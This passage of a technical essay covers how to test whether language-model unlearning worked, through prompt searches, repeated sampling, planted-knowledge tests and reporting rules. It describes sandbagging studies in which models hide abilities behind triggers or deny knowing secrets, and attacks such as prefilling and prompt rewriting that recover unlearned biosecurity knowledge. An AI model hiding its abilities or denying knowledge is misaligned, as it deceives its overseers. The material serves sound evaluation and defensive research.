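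Someone still has to think of the questions for Reload's prompts. The prompts also reveal whom the company is trying to make the model forget, which Newatia and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker form of privacy.

### When a search is worth its cost

The table compares what each approach needs. The figures for calls are estimates from the published settings and do not include the unlearning itself.

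| Approach | What people supply | Calls to a model | Numeric score for outputs | Can people read the prompts? | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | A sentence | One for each output | No | Yes | Anything the model does not mention first |
| Textbook | A subject | About 4,000 per subject | No | Yes | Knowledge that the outside model lacks |
| CONFS | A name | About 200 per person | No | Yes | Facts that no answer leads to |
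| MAGE | A name | About 140 to 880 per person | No | Yes | Facts that involve no names |
| BiForget | A subject | Five hours of computing for Harry Potter | No | Yes | Subjects the model cannot discuss well |
| Bandit search | Task inputs and a scorer | About 3,300 per instruction | Yes | Only after conversion into words | Anything the scorer or the inputs miss |

The estimate for the bandit search uses INSTINCT's budget. A developer who ran three rounds, as Xie and colleagues did, would need about three times as many calls. None of these totals is large for a company with its own model, and the bigger problem is finding a scorer that stays accurate when a search optimizes against it.

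A search therefore makes most sense when a reliable scorer that is easy to run already exists. Code tests and programs that look for security flaws come close to being such scorers. No such scorer exists for facts about a private person, but repeated questioning does not need one, because it checks whether the model gives the same answer again.

The target should also be a behaviour rather than a list of facts. One good instruction can bring out a behaviour such as writing insults across thousands of inputs, but a single instruction for facts about a person would have to bring out a birthplace, an employer and a phone number at once. CONFS and MAGE can instead use one answer to choose the next question, because facts about a person lead to other facts.

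Finally, the prompt should have no obvious wording. Toxicity meets the first two conditions fairly well but fails this one, since the search by Xie and colleagues ended with a plain request. A better candidate would be a model that adds security flaws to its code under some unknown condition, because a scanner could score the code and nobody would know what to type to make the flaws appear.

A developer can find out with little effort whether a target has an obvious wording by writing ten or twenty instructions and scoring the outputs of each. The best instruction then becomes the standard for the search to beat. If the searched prompt does no better on inputs that weren't used to choose either prompt, the hand-written one is the better choice because people can read it and adjust it. If the searched prompt does better, the hand-written instructions are still useful as starting points, and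 their outputs can go into the forget set along with the rest.

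## What the search can miss and how to check

New prompts eventually stop bringing out new material, whether a developer searches for them or writes them by hand. The model may contain no more of the material, or the method may have reached its limit, and the results look the same in both cases. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

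### Why a search misses things

A search can only find prompts that are among its candidates. In INSTINCT, these are sentences that a model writes from soft prompts, so the search can miss triggers that are nothing like sentences. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two models that performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a trigger. One trigger was a string of reserved tokens that do not occur in ordinary text. The other was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the descriptions of the model's tools. A search over the wording of instructions would not try either trigger.

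The scorer can also overlook material other than veiled insults. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that make an unlearned model reveal facts, with a language model as the judge. One model, asked where an invented author grew up, correctly named Karachi. The judge scored this answer 0.20 out of 1 and did not count it as a leak.

If the model has refused every prompt so far and all the scores are near zero, the small network in a bandit search learns to predict zero everywhere. The uncertainty bonus still favours unfamiliar prompts, but the search is close to random. If, say, 20 of INSTINCT's 10,000 candidates would get past the refusals, a search that tried 165 candidates at random would have only a 28% chance of finding any of them.

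Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar limit with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whichever of its own outputs score well. This training recovered most of a hidden ability only if the model could already produce fairly good attempts. Partial credit can help, and the judge in REBEL gives some to refusals that still reveal part of the information.

### Rare outputs

A model may produce the target material under a prompt the search has tried, but so rarely that no sample contains it. If each sample has a probability $p$ of showing the material, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is

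$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per sample | 16 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If 300 samples from a prompt contain none of the target material, that is good evidence that the prompt produces it less than 1% of the time. It is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would produce the material about a thousand times in a million conversations.

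The search may miss a rare output even after sampling it, because the bandit algorithm receives the average score of a prompt's responses. If one response in 100 has a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average rises only to 0.0585, and the search will probably abandon the prompt. A developer who cares about rare material should record the highest score for each prompt as well as the mean.

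To measure how much repeated sampling reveals, Rybak and colleagues asked a small Llama model 400 questions about TOFU authors after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. One answer per question revealed 2% of the facts, ten revealed 18.5%, 100 revealed 34.5% and 1,000 revealed 45.3%.

If every fact had the same chance of appearing, 18.5% after ten samples would imply about 87% after 100. The much slower rise means some facts come out easily, while others are far rarer or gone. It also shows how much testing one answer per question can understate what remains. But large samples give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly accepted one answer in 1,000 would flag 63% of questions after 1,000 samples even if the model knew nothing. The judge here was evidently more accurate than that, because four of the seven unlearned models stayed below 5%.

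### Planted knowledge

A developer can measure what a method misses by planting something in a model and then looking for it as if nobody knew it was there. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with abilities such as writing code. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and measured their success against the model's performance with the password.

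Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the team had locked with a different password.

Taylor and colleagues tested this with a contest between two teams. One team built five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other tried to identify which ones did. Relying mainly on transcripts and prompts, the second team classified only one model correctly, and the only model it judged fit for release was one of the two that hid abilities. Once the rules allowed training, training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both models, though the team ran out of time to try this on every test.

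The same fine-tuning sometimes improved models that had no hidden abilities, so a higher score afterward does not prove that the ability was there before. Recovering hidden abilities also required an example from the right test. Training on other tasks, or training a model not to refuse, did not recover them.

Prompting works better when it does more than ask direct questions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The models often refused to answer direct questions. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. It did much worse in the third, where the model gives hints about a secret word. A search over instructions would not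 find prefilling, because prefilling changes the answer instead of the instruction. The study did not test fine-tuning.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), using models that Hofstätter and colleagues built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of these models have an ordinary password lock. In others, called circuit-broken, training also changed the internal activations when the password is missing, to make the locked ability harder to recover. The table gives percentage accuracy for two versions of the Mistral model.

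| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, and the results on the circuit-broken ones were mixed. Fine-tuning here used only a few examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that a few are not enough for multiple-choice questions, so these results may not contradict the earlier studies. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which tested eleven password-locked models, still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes a model's weights. A developer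 who can use both prompting and fine-tuning should do so, since each recovers abilities that the other misses.

Fine-tuning is harder to use for collecting forget data because it needs a correct example to start from. Training a model on one fact about a person will not reveal which other facts it knows, even though training it on one working program may unlock its coding ability.

For a search that builds a forget set, a planted-knowledge test would have four steps:

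1. Train a copy of the target model on, say, 20 new items, such as invented facts or unusual forms of the target behaviour.
2. Confirm with a known prompt that the copy can produce each one.
3. Have people who don't know the items run the whole search on the copy.
4. Count how many items the resulting forget set contains.

Skipping the second step would make the search look worse than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tried to build models that hide their ability to find difficult security flaws. None fully kept the ability, partly because the original model could not find those flaws reliably.

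If the search finds 16 of the 20 planted items, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Kim and colleagues measured the recall of CONFS in a similar way, with far more facts. Low recall shows that the search misses things. Even if recall is high, the search may still miss material unlike the planted items. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked abilities may be easier to recover than abilities a model conceals strategically.

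Planting an item can also distort the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule. Their written reasoning scored 47% as high as the original model's on a measure of naturalness. Retraining them with DPO recovered a significant part of the loss. Such distortion might make an item easier or harder for a search to find.

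### Saturation as a stopping rule

BiForget stops when new samples add little diversity, a sign that the search has finished that takes less compute to check. This rule depends heavily on what the diversity measure can detect. When Xu and colleagues had a model rephrase individual statements, their measure often levelled off within a single round, because swapping synonyms barely changes an embedding. They had to postpone the check so that each statement got at least one full round.

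The Vendi score can also level off while the search is missing an entire category. Suppose a model can write five kinds of insult with nothing in common, and the search's prompts bring out four of them equally often. The score is 4 after 80, 160 and 320 outputs. The fifth kind might appear only when the input is in another language, in which case more English inputs would never reveal it. Even if one example appeared as the 321st output, the score would rise only to 4.07, which is easy to mistake for noise.

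In the TOFU tests, 500 samples per question revealed 52 of the 400 facts from a model unlearned with AltPO, another relative of NPO. Doubling the number of samples revealed just one more fact, so any reasonable stopping rule would have ended the sampling. REBEL's rewritten prompts then produced 120 leaks, although some may not be genuine, for reasons explained below.

A search's settings can also change how many facts it finds. Rybak and colleagues ran three versions of REBEL on the same 200 questions, each with a different balance between trying many new prompts and refining the best ones. The versions recovered 42%, 47.5% and 51% of the facts. Running only the quickest version would have missed at least 18 facts that a longer search found.

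Saturation therefore suggests only that more samples from the same prompts would probably add little. The Good–Turing estimate quantifies this by dividing the number of subjects seen exactly once by the number of outputs sampled. If six subjects appear only once among 300 outputs, about 2% of further outputs should concern subjects not yet seen. The estimate does not cover what a different kind of prompt would bring out.

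### Searching again after unlearning

Running the same search again after unlearning is a weak check, because unlearning also misses the items the search can't reach. Suppose the model can produce 100 items and the search can reach 70 of them. Unlearning removes those 70, the same search then finds nothing, and the developer reports complete success although the model can still produce the other 30.

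A different method gives a more reliable estimate of how many items remain. If it found 60% of planted items in an earlier test and now finds 18 remaining items, a reasonable estimate is 18/0.6 = 30 in total. This is probably too low when the remaining items are harder to find than the planted ones were.

REBEL is one such method. It starts from an ordinary question about a forgotten fact, has a language model rewrite it many times, keeps the versions that reveal the most, and rewrites those again. It uses up to 4,220 prompts per question. The table shows the percentage of the 400 TOFU facts that leaked. IdkDPO trains the model to prefer the reply "I don't know", and GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term.

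| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.0 | 4.8 | 22.0 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Six unlearned models scored between 21% and 32% on 100 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After REBEL rewrote the questions, the models scored between 31% and 93%.

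The usual tests did not predict these results. One model unlearned with NPO and another with SimNPO had almost the same accuracy on the biosecurity questions and relearned the subject at similar speeds. But REBEL succeeded on 60% of the questions with the NPO model and 33% with the SimNPO model. On TOFU, it succeeded more often with SimNPO than with NPO.

REBEL's figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived, because the model that rewrites the questions has access to the correct answers. Its instructions forbid including them, but later prompts in the Karachi example name the city. With multiple-choice questions, the search stops as soon as the correct option becomes the most likely, and some of the published rewrites ask something different from the original question. An evaluator could measure how much this matters by running the same search with a wrong answer as its goal, or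 on a model that was never trained on the material, but Rybak and colleagues report neither control.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test than bandit search, applying a fixed set of rewordings to biosecurity questions. The original model answered 66.5% correctly. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy averaged about 30% across the rewordings, but one of them brought it back to 57.3%. Reporting only the average would have hidden this failure. None of the other seven unlearning methods showed a comparable recovery, so these results do not mean that unlearning always fails.

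Jang and colleagues also found that format can conceal knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, the model answered with one of the four allowed letters only 40% of the time, but about 40% of those answers were correct.

Another test did not reveal the answer to the model, because it only emphasised words already in the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used the original model to identify the words that mattered most to its answer, then emphasised them for the unlearned model. Across six unlearning methods, this recovered an average of 51.2% of supposedly forgotten answers about news articles and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books.

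The highest rates, 83.3% for news and 50% for books, came from a method that trains on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Reveal and Release subtracts its forget modules in the same way, so it needs this kind of test. But both percentages are multiples of one sixth, so they may be based on very few questions.

The second method could use finetuning instead of prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains models on 450 blatant examples of a behaviour while changing only a small share of their weights. For all five behaviours tested, including sycophancy and laziness, models that already had a hidden form of the behaviour learned it faster than control models. The difference was usually largest when the training changed 3% to 10% of the weights. After unlearning, unusually fast relearning would suggest that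 the model retains some of what it was meant to forget. But this test requires a comparable model that never had the behaviour, which developers of large models seldom have.

### What an evaluator should publish

A claim that unlearning has worked means little unless readers know how hard someone looked for what was left. An evaluator should publish at least five things:

- **Query budget.** This covers the number of prompts, inputs and samples per prompt, including those used for tuning. Results at several budgets are better than one total, because they show whether the search was still finding material when it ended.
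- **Scorer.** Readers need the exact version, the threshold for counting an output and the error rate on a sample that people have checked, including outputs the scorer rejected.
- **Stopping rule.** The evaluator should choose the diversity measure and threshold before the search starts, and publish the whole curve.
- **Recall on planted items.** The report should give the number and kinds of items, how the evaluator confirmed that the model had learned them, and a confidence interval.
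- **Independent second search.** The evaluator should list everything it shares with the first search, such as inputs or a scorer, and give its results on the original model, the unlearned model and a control. The best single prompt belongs in the results along with the average.

If the knowledge is hazardous, the evaluator can publish all these numbers but keep the successful prompts private. The evaluator could then share the prompts with an outside auditor, who would check the results.
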